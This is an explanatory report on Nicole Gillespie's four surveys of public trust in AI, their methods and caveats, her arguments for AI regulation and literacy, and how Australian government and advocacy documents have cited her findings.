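# Nicole Gillespie's public commentary and policy influence on trust in AI and its regulation

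## Who is Nicole Gillespie, and what do her surveys measure?

Nicole Gillespie is an Australian professor of management who studies how people come to trust an organisation or a technology, what damages that trust and what can repair it. She holds the Chair in Trust at the University of Melbourne, a joint post with Melbourne Business School. Since 2020 she has led four surveys of public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI), in partnership with the professional services firm KPMG. The most recent covered 47 countries. She uses the results in articles and interviews to argue for stronger regulation of AI.

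Gillespie trained as an organisational psychologist, and most of her earlier research is not about AI. The publications in Melbourne Business School's profile *Nicole Gillespie* include a 2009 paper on how organisations regain trust after a failure and a 2016 meta-analysis of trust and team performance. She also specialises in measurement, and the US Army has used trust measures that she worked on, according to KPMG's profile *Nicole Gillespie*.

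Gillespie joined the University of Queensland's business school in January 2010, after posts that included Warwick Business School in the UK and Swinburne University of Technology, according to the University of Queensland's *Professor Nicole Gillespie*. She co-led the Trust, Ethics and Governance Alliance research group there and held the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust. UQ Business School had created that chair with KPMG Australia while royal commissions, Australia's most powerful public inquiries, were exposing misconduct in large organisations. She then moved to the University of Melbourne, where her new post included a focus on trust in AI and a research programme with KPMG Australia, according to the university's *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie*. She has also served on a think tank on responsible AI at Australia's National AI Centre. The University of Melbourne's *Prof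 Nicole Gillespie* lists her journal articles from 2026, including one on public acceptance of AI in health care and a case study of AI in public services.

### The four surveys

Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis surveyed only Australians for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They then extended the study to four more countries and published the results in June 2021, with a University of Queensland press release, *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). For *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 17 countries that they considered regional leaders in AI activity and readiness. They finished collecting answers just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers the same 17 countries and 30 more.

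| Survey | Countries | Respondents | Fieldwork or publication | Headline trust figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Australia | 2,575 | Fieldwork 24 June to 21 July 2020 | 31% willing to trust AI |
| 2021 | Australia, Canada, Germany, UK, US | Over 6,000 | Published June 2021 | 72% "don't trust" AI, with Australians the least trusting |
| 2023 | 17 | Over 17,000 | Fieldwork late 2022, published February 2023 | 39% willing, 61% "wary" |
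| 2025 | 47 | 48,340 | Fieldwork November 2024 to mid-January 2025, published April 2025 | 46% willing, 54% "wary"; Australia 36% willing |

For the 2020 survey, the team used a research panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. They matched the sample to official statistics on gender, age and state, and its incomes were broadly in line too. The share who had downloaded COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app, was 43 per cent, similar to the 44 per cent in an Australian National University survey from May 2020.

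"Nationally representative" also has a limited meaning in the 2025 survey. Gillespie and colleagues collected at least 1,000 online responses per country and matched each sample to national statistics on gender, age and region. This doesn't mean that every adult had an equal chance of selection, and the samples may still differ from the population on other traits, such as comfort with computers. Gillespie and colleagues note that people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries, that respondents in three were more urban than the general population, and that they had no reliable location data for two. Professional translators put the questions into each country's languages, and separate translators put them back into English to check that the meaning hadn't changed.

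The overall figures need one more piece of care. An average of 1,028 people answered per country, so Estonia has about as much weight in the pooled sample as India. The published percentages fit this equal weighting. By the International Monetary Fund's classification, which the team adopted, 30 of the 47 countries are advanced economies and 17 are emerging ones. Trust stood at 39 per cent in the advanced group and 57 per cent in the emerging group, and

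$$\frac{30 \times 39 + 17 \times 57}{47} \approx 45.5,$$

which agrees with the headline 46 per cent once one allows for rounding. The same sum reproduces the headline figure for acceptance of AI (72 per cent, from 65 and 84). If the team had weighted countries by population, India and China would dominate and the trust figure would sit much closer to 57. The 46 per cent is therefore a statement about the average country in the study, and a poor estimate of the share of the world's people who trust AI.

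### Who paid and who designed

KPMG has taken part in all four surveys. The University of Queensland and KPMG published the 2020 report together, and Steve Lockey and colleagues list three Queensland researchers and five KPMG advisers. The university said that Gillespie, Lockey and Caitlin Curtis led the 2021 study "in partnership with KPMG". Gillespie held the KPMG chair at the time.

Public money also went into the 2023 survey. Gillespie and colleagues name two funding sources, an Australian Government Research Support Package grant to the university's AI Collaboratory and the KPMG Chair in Trust grant. They state that the Queensland team led the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. A fifth author, Ali Akbari, was from outside that team and had been one of the KPMG advisers in 2020.

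The Chair in Trust partnership between the University of Melbourne and KPMG Australia funded the 2025 survey, with further funds from KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university. The funding statement lists no government grant. Gillespie and colleagues write that she and Lockey led the work from design to reporting, and that the team took advice from a board of academics and industry experts "while maintaining independence" over the research. Several of the KPMG advisers from 2020 were also in the 2025 advisory group.

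### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

When people say they trust something, they may mean that it seems reliable, that they are happy to use it, or only that they don't object to it. Gillespie's surveys measure these separately, and the results are very different.

The surveys measure trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system. Vulnerability is also a main theme of *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in which Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues found that researchers knew little about the vulnerabilities that different groups face when they deal with AI. The questionnaire covers both people's willingness to rely on a system's output, which can harm them if a recommendation is wrong, and their willingness to give it information, which can harm them if someone misuses it. In 2020, respondents rated their willingness to do each on a seven-point scale from "completely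 unwilling" to "completely willing". Australians were a little more reluctant to share information (45 per cent unwilling, mean score 3.5) than to rely on the system's output (40 per cent unwilling, mean score 3.7).

Trustworthiness refers to the qualities of a system that would justify trust, not the respondent's readiness to depend on it. Because the researchers are asking the public, they measure perceived trustworthiness. In 2020 they divided it into "ability", which is whether AI produces accurate and reliable output, and "integrity and humanity", which is whether its makers follow sound ethical principles, are open about data and respect people's rights. For AI in general, 56 per cent of Australians agreed that it had ability, but only 33 per cent agreed that it had integrity and humanity. In 2023 and 2025 the team again found more faith in what AI can do than in its safety and security.

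Acceptance is weaker than either. In 2020 Lockey and colleagues measured it with a single question, which asked people to pick the word that best described their view of AI:

| Reject | Tolerate | Accept | Approve | Embrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 28% | 42% | 16% | 7% |

The last three columns show that 65 per cent of Australians at least accepted AI, while 31 per cent in the same survey were willing to trust it. The 2025 figures show a similar gap, with 72 per cent accepting AI and 46 per cent trusting it. These answers are consistent, because someone may accept that a hospital uses AI to read scans and still hesitate to act on the results without a doctor. A low trust figure therefore doesn't measure how many people want AI gone.

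### From a seven-point scale to a headline

The team groups the seven answers into three categories to calculate percentages. "Completely unwilling", "unwilling" and "somewhat unwilling" count as unwilling. The midpoint, "neither willing nor unwilling", counts as neutral. Every answer above the midpoint counts as willing, so a respondent who is only "somewhat willing" is counted as trusting.

In 2020, 39 per cent of Australian respondents were unwilling to trust AI in general, 30 per cent were neutral and 31 per cent were willing. A headline writer could fairly report that about a third of Australians trust AI, or that about two in five are unwilling to. The writer could also combine the neutral and unwilling answers and report that 69 per cent don't trust it. This is literally true, since neutral respondents haven't expressed trust, but most readers will think it means that 69 per cent distrust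 AI, when the true figure is 39 per cent.

The 2021 headline figure, that 72 per cent of people don't trust AI, was almost certainly calculated in this last way. The press release has no breakdown, but 72 per cent is close to the 69 per cent from the Australian survey a year earlier. If the figure counted only people unwilling to trust AI, their share across the five countries would have to be nearly twice that in the Australian survey.

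From 2023 the reports use more careful wording. Gillespie and colleagues call 61 per cent of people "wary" and explain that the word covers both ambivalence and unwillingness. The wary 54 per cent in 2025 likewise include everyone outside the willing 46 per cent, and they describe the wary in advanced economies as "unwilling or unsure". The publicity lost this distinction again. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* opens by stating that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI", which counts neutral respondents as unwilling. The willing figure is safer to quote because it excludes neutral answers.

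The meaning of "AI" has also varied between surveys. In 2020 Australians were less willing to trust AI in health care, policing, human resources and financial investment (27 per cent) than AI in general (31 per cent). In 2025 each respondent read a definition of AI, then was randomly assigned a description of generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request), AI in health care, AI in human resources, or AI systems in general, and answered the trust questions about that one. The 46 per cent therefore appears to combine answers about all four, with only about a quarter of respondents answering about AI in general.

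### Which surveys can be compared

Gillespie and colleagues found that trust in AI fell and worry grew between late 2022 and late 2024 in the 17 countries they surveyed both times. The headline figures for trust rise from 28 per cent in 2021 (the remainder after the 72) to 39 in 2023 and 46 in 2025, but they aren't comparable because they cover different sets of countries.

The apparent rise is mainly due to a change in which countries were surveyed. All five countries in the 2021 study are rich. The 2023 survey added Brazil, China, India and South Africa, where trust was highest, and by 2025 emerging economies made up more than a third of the list. Country mix probably isn't the whole explanation. Applying the 2025 averages for advanced and emerging economies to the 2023 mix of 13 advanced and four emerging gives about 43 per cent, still above 39. The applications also changed. In 2022 the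 team asked about security systems and the recommender systems that choose news and products for people, and respondents were especially reluctant to share information with both. Neither was among the four applications in 2025.

The comparison across the 17 countries is therefore the one to rely on for a trend. Gillespie and colleagues note that it uses only a selection of questions and that the two samples are independent, so it can show that a country's average changed but not whether any individual changed their mind.

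Australia is the only country in all four surveys, but its results are also hard to compare over time. In 2020, 31 per cent of Australians were willing to trust AI, and HCAMag's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* gives 36 per cent for 2025. A five-point gap is more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size, but the 2020 figure is for AI in general, while the 2025 figure seems to combine four cases. The figures do support the simpler claim that only about a third of Australians were willing to trust AI in both years.

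Acceptance is even harder to track over time. In 2023 the team reported that a third of people had high acceptance of AI and 67 per cent had low to moderate acceptance. In 2025 they reported that 72 per cent accept its use. The two reports evidently use different cutoffs for acceptance, so the higher figure is not evidence that the public became more accepting of AI.

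## What does she argue in her articles, interviews and talks?

Gillespie argues that governments should regulate AI more strongly because the public wants this and because people are more willing to trust AI when they believe the law protects them. She has made much the same argument since 2020. People want AI's benefits, and many already enjoy them. Most also worry about harm, and a large minority say they have suffered or seen some. People doubt that the current rules are adequate, but those who consider them adequate trust AI more. Gillespie concludes that governments should strengthen the rules, enforce them and tell the public about them. She also wants organisations to adopt assurance mechanisms, which are checks that show they use AI responsibly, such as accuracy monitoring or an independent ethics review. And she wants people to develop AI literacy, which means knowing what AI is,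 when they are using it and how to use it well.

The 2025 survey has figures for most of these steps. The global figures below come from Gillespie and colleagues, and the Australian figures come from Melbourne Business School's *The Australian Story*.

| Survey answer | 47 countries | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Have experienced or seen benefits from AI | Three in four | 55% |
| Worry about negative outcomes | Four in five | 78% |
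| Have experienced or seen negative outcomes | Two in five | 37% |
| Think AI regulation is needed | 70% | 77% |
| Think current rules and safeguards are adequate | 43% | 30% |
| Know of any law or policy on AI in their country | 17% | 10% |
| Would be more willing to trust AI with assurance mechanisms | 83% | 83% |

The table leaves out the link between adequate rules and trust because it is a correlation between answers. Low awareness of existing law helps explain why Gillespie asks governments to publicise the rules as well as improve them. If nine in ten Australians know of no law or policy on AI, many of those who call the rules inadequate are judging rules they have never heard of. It's hard to tell from these answers how much of the problem is weak law and how much is poor publicity.

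### The 2020 article on regulation and literacy

Gillespie has presented her results to general readers mainly in The Conversation, a website where academics write about their research. In the first article, *Australians have low trust in artificial intelligence* (2020), Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey reported that 96 per cent of Australians expected AI to be regulated. Only about a third thought existing law was enough to make AI safe, while 45 per cent disagreed and 20 per cent were ambivalent. Belief that the law was sufficient was the strongest of four "drivers" of trust. Lockey and colleagues list the others as AI's uncertain impact on society, its expected effect on jobs, and familiarity with the technology. Curtis and colleagues therefore called for a stronger legal framework that is better explained to the public. They also noted that over 68 per cent of Australians had moderate to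 high confidence in the federal government and its agencies to regulate AI in the public interest.

The 96 per cent figure is much higher than the ones Gillespie has quoted since. In the University of Queensland press release *Most Australians don't trust AI in the workplace* (February 2023), she put the share of Australians who expect regulation at 70 per cent. In 2025 it was 77 per cent. Opinion is unlikely to have changed so much in under three years, so the difference probably comes from how the team asked the question. In 2025 respondents could agree or disagree that regulation is needed, or say they were unsure. The later figures are safer to quote. The share of Australians who thought the current rules adequate has changed much less. It was about 35 per cent in 2020, 35 per cent in 2023 and 30 per cent in 2025.

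The 2020 article also proposed a public literacy programme. Sixty-one per cent of Australians reported a low understanding of AI, and 59 per cent didn't know that social media apps use it. Curtis and colleagues suggested Finland as a model, where a government-backed course aimed to teach more than 5 million EU citizens about AI and had enrolled over 530,000. They saw demand for something similar in Australia, because 86 per cent of respondents wanted to know more about AI. Interest now looks weaker. In 2025 only 49 per cent of Australians reported moderate or high interest in learning more, the lowest share in any of the 47 countries. The two questions may not be the same, but such a course would be harder to fill today.

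### Three articles on AI at work

Gillespie's next three articles in The Conversation are about the workplace. They offer advice to employers and employees, and none repeats the 2020 call for stronger laws.

Gillespie wrote the first of these, *A survey of over 17,000 people*, with Curtis, Javad Pool and Steven Lockey in 2023. They reported that 48 per cent of employees were wary of trusting AI at work. Most people were happy for AI to automate tasks or help them with their own work, but fewer wanted employers to use it to monitor staff, assess their performance or make other personnel decisions.

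The survey also asked how a human manager and an AI system should share decisions such as whom to hire or promote. The most popular answers were 75 per cent human and 25 per cent AI control, or an equal split. Few people wanted full automation, but most preferred some AI involvement to a manager deciding alone. Gillespie and colleagues warned of tension inside organisations, because managers usually decide whether to adopt AI and are more comfortable with it than other staff. Only 29 per cent of employees overall thought that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated.

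The article ends with what people need before they will trust AI. On average, 97 per cent of respondents rated each of the team's principles for trustworthy AI as important. Such high agreement shows broad support for the principles but gives employers little help in deciding which to put first.

The second workplace article, Gillespie and Lockey's *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns*, came out with the 2025 survey. They reported that 58 per cent of employees intentionally use AI at work and that 67 per cent had seen gains in efficiency, but they gave more space to misuse. Among employees who use AI, 47 per cent had used it in ways that "could be considered inappropriate", 66 per cent had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent had made mistakes in their work because of it.

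These percentages include everyone who had ever done the thing in question, even rarely. The breakdown by Gillespie and colleagues is less dramatic:

| Employees who use AI at work | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Avoided revealing their use of AI | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Put company information into a public AI tool | 52% | 14% | 34% |
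| Used AI in a way that could be considered inappropriate | 53% | 16% | 31% |

So about two in five employees who use AI rely on unchecked output with any regularity, which is still a serious problem for employers but well short of two-thirds. Gillespie and Lockey also wrote that 66 per cent had used AI tools without knowing whether this was allowed, which appears to be a mistake, since the full survey report gives 56 per cent.

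Gillespie and colleagues recommend training, clear policies, accountability systems, and a workplace where people feel safe to admit how they use AI. They suggest that a lack of training and governance contributes to the misuse, since only 34 per cent of employees said their organisation had a policy to guide the use of generative AI. The survey only partly supports this. Employees were most likely to break rules or upload sensitive material where their organisation had banned generative AI (67 per cent), less likely where it had a policy to guide use (56 per cent) and least likely where it had no policy (33 per cent). This is partly because employees can't break a policy that doesn't exist, and organisations may also write policies because their staff already use AI heavily. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that bans may not work and that a policy alone doesn't guarantee compliance.

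The evidence for training is mixed too. Employees who rate their own AI literacy highly also report checking AI output more carefully, but both measures are self-assessments. Employees under 35 misuse AI more than older ones, although younger people are more likely to have had AI training. Their greater use of AI could explain the misuse. Training may well help, but finding out by how much would take a trial in which some staff are trained and others are not.

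Lockey and Gillespie (2025) returned to the subject that October in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but has too little substance to be useful, so a colleague has to repair it. They gave the example of Deloitte Australia, a consultancy that had just apologised for AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the federal government. They also cited a survey by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab, in which 40 per cent of US workers said they had received workslop in the past month and each case took almost two hours to sort out.

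This article has the most practical advice of the four. Lockey and Gillespie advise employees to first ask whether AI is the best way to do the task, then check the output as an editor would and, when the stakes are high, say how they used AI. They advise employers to decide where AI is most valuable, make clear who is responsible for what, and track the results. They blame workslop on how people use the tools and don't think the tools inevitably produce it, so they emphasize AI literacy. They disclosed that the KPMG partnership funds Lockey's position.

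### The "clear public mandate"

The case for regulation returned in Gillespie's press interviews. In 2025 she told Government News' *Mandate for stronger AI regulation* that there was "a clear public mandate" for stronger regulation and governance of AI in Australia and in all 47 countries surveyed. She added that governments need to enforce the rules as well as write them, and to explain how existing laws already apply to AI. Government News also listed the study's recommendations for governments and regulators:

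- find the gaps in current law
- speed up AI regulation, both national and international
- work with other countries on consistent standards
- invest in ways to combat misinformation
- invest in public training and education on AI

"Mandate" is a fair word for Australia, where 77 per cent want regulation and only 30 per cent think the current safeguards are adequate. It is too strong to apply to all 47 countries. In India only 48 per cent agreed that AI regulation is needed, and majorities in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates thought there was already too much regulation.

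The claim that people want "stronger" regulation also needs support, because respondents were asked whether regulation is needed, and someone content with current law could say yes. The question on whether there is too much regulation is a better test. In advanced economies, 45 per cent disagreed that there was too much and 20 per cent agreed. In emerging economies, 32 per cent disagreed and 38 per cent agreed. Demand for more regulation therefore comes mostly from advanced economies.

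None of these questions mentions a drawback of regulation, and people may want it less if it slows innovation. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards, has tested this with a survey of more than 2,000 Australians. Its *8 things to know about artificial intelligence* reports that most preferred clear rules that protect people while allowing innovation. When they could choose only between minimal and strict rules, 69 per cent chose strict ones, even if that meant slower innovation. Minderoo is not a neutral source, but its result suggests that Australians would support regulation despite this drawback.

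Government News also reported that 81 per cent of Australians would be more willing to trust AI if they knew responsible governance practices were in place and the country adhered to international standards. Melbourne Business School puts the Australian figure for assurances at 83 per cent. The 81 per cent figure may refer to a narrower set of assurances, but the 83 per cent figure is the better one to use because the team published it.

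The global figure is also 83 per cent. It seems to be an average of the results for eight assurances that Gillespie and colleagues asked about separately, which have a mean of 82.6. A right to opt out of having one's data used scored highest, at 86 per cent, and assurance by an independent third party scored lowest, at 74 per cent. Laws, regulations or policies on responsible use scored 84 per cent, about the same as accuracy monitoring, staff training and a human's power to override the system. People evidently find almost any safeguard reassuring when asked about it in a survey, so the answers are a weak guide to which safeguard a government or company should fund first.

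### Who should regulate

Gillespie said in a University of Queensland press release that the community "expects an independent regulator, rather than reliance on industry governance". The proposal for a dedicated AI regulator in Australia is sometimes linked to KPMG. James Mabbott, the partner in charge of KPMG Futures, told iTnews in 2023 that people expected Australia to set up an independent AI regulator (*Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI*). In the press release, Mabbott talked about what organisations can do to earn trust, such as adopting codes of conduct and ethics certifications. Both he and Gillespie described what the public expects without recommending a particular body.

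By 2025 the independent regulator had slipped down the list. Respondents could support several kinds of regulation at once, and Gillespie and colleagues found majorities for all five:

| Who should regulate AI | Agree, 47 countries |
|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% |
| Industry, government and regulators together | 71% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% |
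| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% |

Australians were more supportive than average of regulation by the government and existing regulators, at 80 per cent. The recommendations listed in Government News do not include a new regulator and put more weight on international standards. The change is sensible given the figures, though someone who wants a new regulator could still cite the survey's 64 per cent in support.

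### Talks in 2025 and 2026

Gillespie's talks have focused more on AI literacy and the conditions for adopting AI. In September 2025 the Malaysian radio station BFM released *Building Trust in the Age of AI at Work*, a half-hour podcast that covered why adoption is outpacing governance and how overreliance changes the way employees behave. It also covered four "pathways" to trust from the 2025 survey. The knowledge pathway is AI literacy and training, the motivational pathway is the benefits people expect, and the uncertainty pathway is their worry about risks. The institutional pathway combines the belief that rules are adequate with confidence in the organisations that build and use AI, and it had the strongest link with trust in the team's statistical model.

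In May 2026 Gillespie attended a meeting on AI policy at Parliament House in Canberra with the deputy prime minister and two other ministers. On trust, the main conclusion of Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* is that public support depends on visible safeguards, which is close to her own argument. But the foundation quotes participants anonymously, so none of the remarks can safely be credited to her.

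The next month she gave an interview to The Squiz, an Australian podcast, about calibrating trust and fears for elections. Calibrating trust means trusting a system only as much as it deserves, so a fall in trust can be a good sign. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees' trust in AI at work fell between 2022 and 2024 in 10 of the 17 countries they could compare, and they called this a "healthy recalibration" by people who had seen the tools make errors. They also report that 57 per cent of Australians worry that AI-generated content or bots are manipulating elections, and that 90 per cent want laws and action against AI-generated misinformation.

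Gillespie spoke to a business audience at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event, which CommBank's *How do we build trust in AI?* (2026) described that July. The bank's chief risk officer opened the panel by warning that without trust, companies can't scale AI and the country will miss out on its value. Gillespie began with literacy, which she called a "cross-cutting enabler", and said that people who don't understand AI are vulnerable to both hype and scaremongering. She had used the same phrase a year earlier in O'Neill's *Australia’s distrust in AI spurs calls for greater governance* (2025), which reported the survey for human resources managers. Literacy came at the end of the 2020 article and now comes first in her talks, although her model still gives institutions a much larger role in trust.

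She also told the panel that 70 per cent of Australians don't think current regulation and governance are sufficient to make AI safe, and she presented this as what sets Australia apart. That figure combines the 56 per cent who disagreed that safeguards are adequate with the 14 per cent who were neutral. But Australia isn't unusual among rich countries. The equivalent share is 71 per cent in the United States and 77 per cent in New Zealand, Finland and Japan.

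In the same talk Gillespie praised the Australian government, which she said had "gone a long way" in simplifying and clarifying its guidance. Her praise fits her argument about organisations, since clear guidance makes it easier for companies to set up their own checks. Guidance does less to address her argument about law, because companies don't have to follow it. The government had dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails, ten legal duties for AI in high-risk settings, in late 2025.

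## How have governments and international bodies used her findings?

Australian officials have used Gillespie's findings mainly to describe the problem of Australians' low trust in AI. The Prime Minister's department named her 2023 survey in a briefing on AI in public services. While developing the mandatory guardrails, the industry department argued that low trust was slowing AI adoption, and one figure in that process probably came from her. The government then dropped the guardrails but kept trust as a goal. This evidence is all Australian, so it doesn't show whether the OECD, UN bodies or other governments have relied on her surveys.

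### The 2023 consultation

On 1 June 2023 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry and science minister, released the discussion paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The government wanted to know whether existing consumer, privacy, copyright and other laws protected people enough. In the accompanying press release, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic said the next step was to "build trust and public confidence in these critical technologies".

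Cyber Daily's *Australian government releases discussion paper on the responsible use of AI* (2023) reports that the government said AI was still generally untrusted and hoped to change this through "appropriate safeguards". The UTS Human Technology Institute's *HTI Submission to the DISR Discussion Paper* welcomed the same reasoning, that good regulation builds trust and trust lets the country benefit from AI. Gillespie had argued this since 2020, but many others make the argument too. Neither Husic's press release nor Cyber Daily's report names a survey, so they don't show that she was the source of the government's reasoning.

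KPMG Australia's August 2023 submission to an Australian consultation, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, cites all three surveys that Gillespie had completed by then. It uses one figure from the latest, which found that only two in five people thought current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI use safe. KPMG argued that without suitable laws people would go on distrusting AI, which would then probably fall short of its potential. The two-in-five figure is an average for 17 countries. The Australian figure was lower, at 35 per cent, and would have suited the consultation better.

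KPMG made 16 recommendations. It wanted the government to build on existing privacy, discrimination and consumer law, and to consider the European Union's approach of stricter rules for high-risk uses. To raise trust, it suggested certification, auditing and a public education campaign that would also explain the protections people already have. It warned that self-regulation might not be enough, but also that complex new rules could drive innovation out of the country.

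KPMG also asked the government to identify a lead regulator to develop and enforce AI law. James Mabbott, one of the four KPMG partners who signed the submission, did not go as far when he told iTnews that year what the public expected. Gillespie did not sign the submission, although many of its recommendations overlap with hers. KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it uses AI itself and audits and advises organisations that would have to follow any new rules.

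### A citation by the Prime Minister's department

The clearest official citation of Gillespie's work is in a briefing by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?* The briefing mentions the University of Queensland and KPMG study in its text and names Gillespie and her four co-authors in its notes. Officials were still consulting sources for it in September 2023, after submissions to the industry department had closed.

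The officials used three of the survey's Australian figures. In the text, they report that 44 per cent of Australians believed the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, and that 35 per cent agreed that safeguards such as regulation were adequate. In a note, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet adds that 34 per cent were willing to trust AI, and that trust in Australia was low relative to Brazil, India, China, South Africa and Singapore. Most of those countries are emerging economies, where trust is generally higher.

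The department used these figures as background to a question about public services, not to argue for an AI law. It then turned to a government survey with more specific questions, in which 42 per cent of people trusted government to use AI responsibly to speed up services, while 34 per cent distrusted its use of AI for personalised advice or services. Among people who said they knew AI "very well", 70 per cent trusted government to use it for faster services, compared with 37 per cent of those with slight knowledge. An agency deciding where to introduce AI would learn more from these answers than from a general trust figure.

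Officials also expected the Robodebt scandal to affect public attitudes for the foreseeable future. Robodebt was a government scheme that used automated calculations to pursue people for welfare debts, many of which they did not owe. It didn't use AI, but the officials thought most people wouldn't care about the difference. Low trust in government AI may therefore partly reflect how Australians have seen government use automation, and a new AI law would not quickly change that.

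The department also cited Gillespie's study to claim that Australians' trust in AI had increased as they became more aware of it. The headline figures alone are weak evidence for this. The share of Australians willing to trust AI was 31 per cent in 2020 and 34 per cent in 2023, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of about 2,600 and 1,000 people. Even a real increase wouldn't show that greater awareness had caused it.

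### Where did the "one-third" figure come from?

The government published its interim response to the consultation on 17 January 2024. Cyber Daily quotes its statement that "only one-third of Australians agree Australia has adequate guardrails" to make AI safe. The government attributed this figure to unnamed "surveys".

Gillespie's work is the most likely source. The 35 per cent from her 2023 survey is close to a third, and the Prime Minister's department had already quoted it. Her 2020 survey also found about a third, which would explain the plural "surveys". The citation is unconfirmed because another survey could have produced a similar number.

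If the figure is hers, the government changed its meaning slightly. Her team asked whether current laws and safeguards were enough to make the *use* of AI safe. The government wrote of "guardrails" for AI's design, development and deployment, and used the same word for the new duties it was considering. A reader could easily conclude that two-thirds of Australians wanted those duties, but the question was about existing protections, and some of the two-thirds were undecided.

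The government used the figure to explain why businesses were slow to adopt AI. *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* (Campbell, 2024) quotes the government describing low public trust as a "handbrake" on adoption. Campbell was writing for the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, an Australian research centre. The centre's influence is easier to trace because the government named its submission as the basis for a diagram of the harms that can arise at each stage of an AI system's development.

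The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) lists low trust as one of five barriers to AI adoption, along with a lack of skills, poor IT infrastructure, financial barriers and uncertainty about regulation. The government's main reason for considering mandatory safeguards was the risk of harm rather than low trust. It said existing laws probably didn't do enough to prevent harm before it happened, and in high-risk settings the harm could be impossible to reverse.

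The government drew that conclusion from more than 500 submissions. Almost all submitters wanted it to act on AI's harms, and most agreed that voluntary promises by companies were insufficient. But industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. A general finding that the public wants regulation couldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides proposed some form of it.

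### The rise and fall of the mandatory guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) set out the proposed guardrails that September. Companies that developed or used AI in high-risk settings would have had to test their systems, be open about how they worked and take responsibility for managing the risks. The department offered three ways to make these duties law:

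- add them to existing laws, one sector at a time
- pass a framework law and amend existing laws to fit it
- pass a new AI Act for the whole economy

The department repeated that low trust was slowing adoption, but cited no source for this in its introduction. The next sentence, about the public's expectation that governments will make AI safe, has a footnote to a different University of Queensland survey, by Saeri, Noetel and Graham. Because the surveys share a university, readers could easily credit Gillespie by mistake.

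The guardrails also resemble the assurance mechanisms in her surveys, such as accuracy monitoring. AI regulation elsewhere already included similar duties, so the resemblance isn't good evidence that the department took the guardrails from her. The department wanted Australian rules to work alongside those of other countries, and noted that the guardrails would bring Australia closer to the EU's law and to proposals in Canada and the UK.

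Husic left the portfolio in May 2025. Later that year the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails, Capital Brief reported. The commission wanted the government to look for gaps in existing law first and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. In its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the commission warned that poorly designed regulation could stifle the development and adoption of AI.

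The industry department and the commission therefore both wanted to increase AI adoption but disagreed about how to do it. The department expected regulation to increase adoption by building trust, while the commission feared that regulation could reduce it. Gillespie's surveys are relevant to the department's claim, but they don't measure what regulation costs businesses or how it affects innovation, so they can't settle the disagreement.

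In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), released on 2 December, the government chose to rely on existing laws and left out the guardrails. It still promised legal and ethical frameworks that would "protect rights and build trust". It also announced an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI and share information about its risks. The institute has A$29.9 million in funding, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan*.

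The plan's introduction focuses on investment and use. The department reports that Australia attracted A$10 billion in data centre investment in 2024 and ranks third in the world, adjusted for population, in use of the AI model Claude. This heavy use suggests that many people will use AI without much trust in it, though use of one product doesn't disprove the idea that low trust holds back adoption. The department's suggested data sources for tracking the plan's progress include official statistics, reports on jobs and skills, and a tracker of business adoption, but it doesn't name a survey of public trust. It could therefore record rising adoption without learning whether trust has risen too.

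It is hard to tell how much weight ministers gave to public opinion. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released part of a briefing to ministers under freedom-of-information law, but blacked out nearly everything except a short history of the consultations, which began in March 2022. The Australian Government relied on the National AI Plan again in its 2026 response to a Senate inquiry on AI adoption.

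### Campaigners and researchers

Groups that want stricter rules have used Gillespie's figures more directly. In April 2025, shortly before a federal election, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety published a scorecard of the parties' AI policies. The group wanted an independent, well-funded AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails and clear legal liability. Only the Greens and three smaller parties fully backed its proposals.

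The group promoted the scorecard with results from the 2025 survey. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* carries its press release, and some of the claims are stronger than the survey supports:

| Claim in the press release | Australian result in Gillespie's surveys |
|---|---|
| Trust is at a record low | 31% willing to trust AI in 2020, 34% in 2023 and 36% in 2025 |
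| Half have experienced or seen harm | 37% |
| More than three-quarters want stronger regulation | 77% agree that regulation is needed |
| Less than a third think safeguards are adequate | 30% |
| Nearly three in five fear that AI is manipulating elections | 57% |
| Nine in ten support laws against AI misinformation | 90% |

The last three claims are accurate. The claim about stronger regulation goes a little beyond the question. The harm figure is well above the university's published figure. "Record low" is the most misleading claim because it is in the headline and Australian trust figures have risen slightly, though the surveys differ too much to safely call this a trend.

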